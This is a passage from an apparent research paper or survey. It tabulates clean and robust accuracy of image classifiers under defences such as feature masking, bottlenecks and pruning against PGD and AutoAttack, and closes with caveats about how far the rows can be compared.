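| CRDR codec, ordinary classifier | ImageNet | – / 61.72 | – / 8.86 | 100-step PGD, 8/255 |
| CRDR codec, robust classifier | ImageNet | 78.98 / 77.10 | 49.42 / 41.66 | PGD, 8/255 |
| DeepCloak, 1% of features masked | CIFAR-10 | 94.30 / 93.72 | 29.61 / 39.23 | One step, about 10/255 |
| 50 features masked per image | CIFAR-10 | 84.68 / 82.15 | 47.33 / 63.40 | 20-step PGD, 8/255, not adaptive |
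| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 93.68 / 93.60 | 73.71 / 73.10 | Adaptive, 8/255 |
| CEB bottleneck, best run | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.0 / 15.8 | Several PGD attacks, 8/255 |
| MID bottleneck | FaceScrub | 95.8 / 95.0 | 12.2 / 0.6 | AutoAttack, 0.0025 |
| Layer of 2 dimensions instead of 10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.3 / 58.7 | 13.8 / 11.5 | PGD, 2/255 |
| HARP, 99% of weights pruned | CIFAR-10 | 81.30 / 83.11 | 49.48 / 45.50 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
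| HYDRA, 99% of weights pruned | CIFAR-10 | 79.28 / 72.21 | 46.92 / 38.80 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| HARP, 75% pruned as whole filters | SVHN | 90.70 / 92.07 | 42.08 / 46.80 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Adversarial training, Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.20 / 79.57 | 0.00 / 41.93 | PGD, 8/255 |

The robust accuracy figures can be compared only within a row, because an attack at 2/255 or with a single step is much easier to withstand than AutoAttack at 8/255. Four rows besides adversarial training show a gain in robust accuracy. The two masking results come from attacks that may not have accounted for the mask, and the CEB figure is the best of several training runs with widely varying results. In the SVHN row, the pruned network also had more adversarial training than the original.
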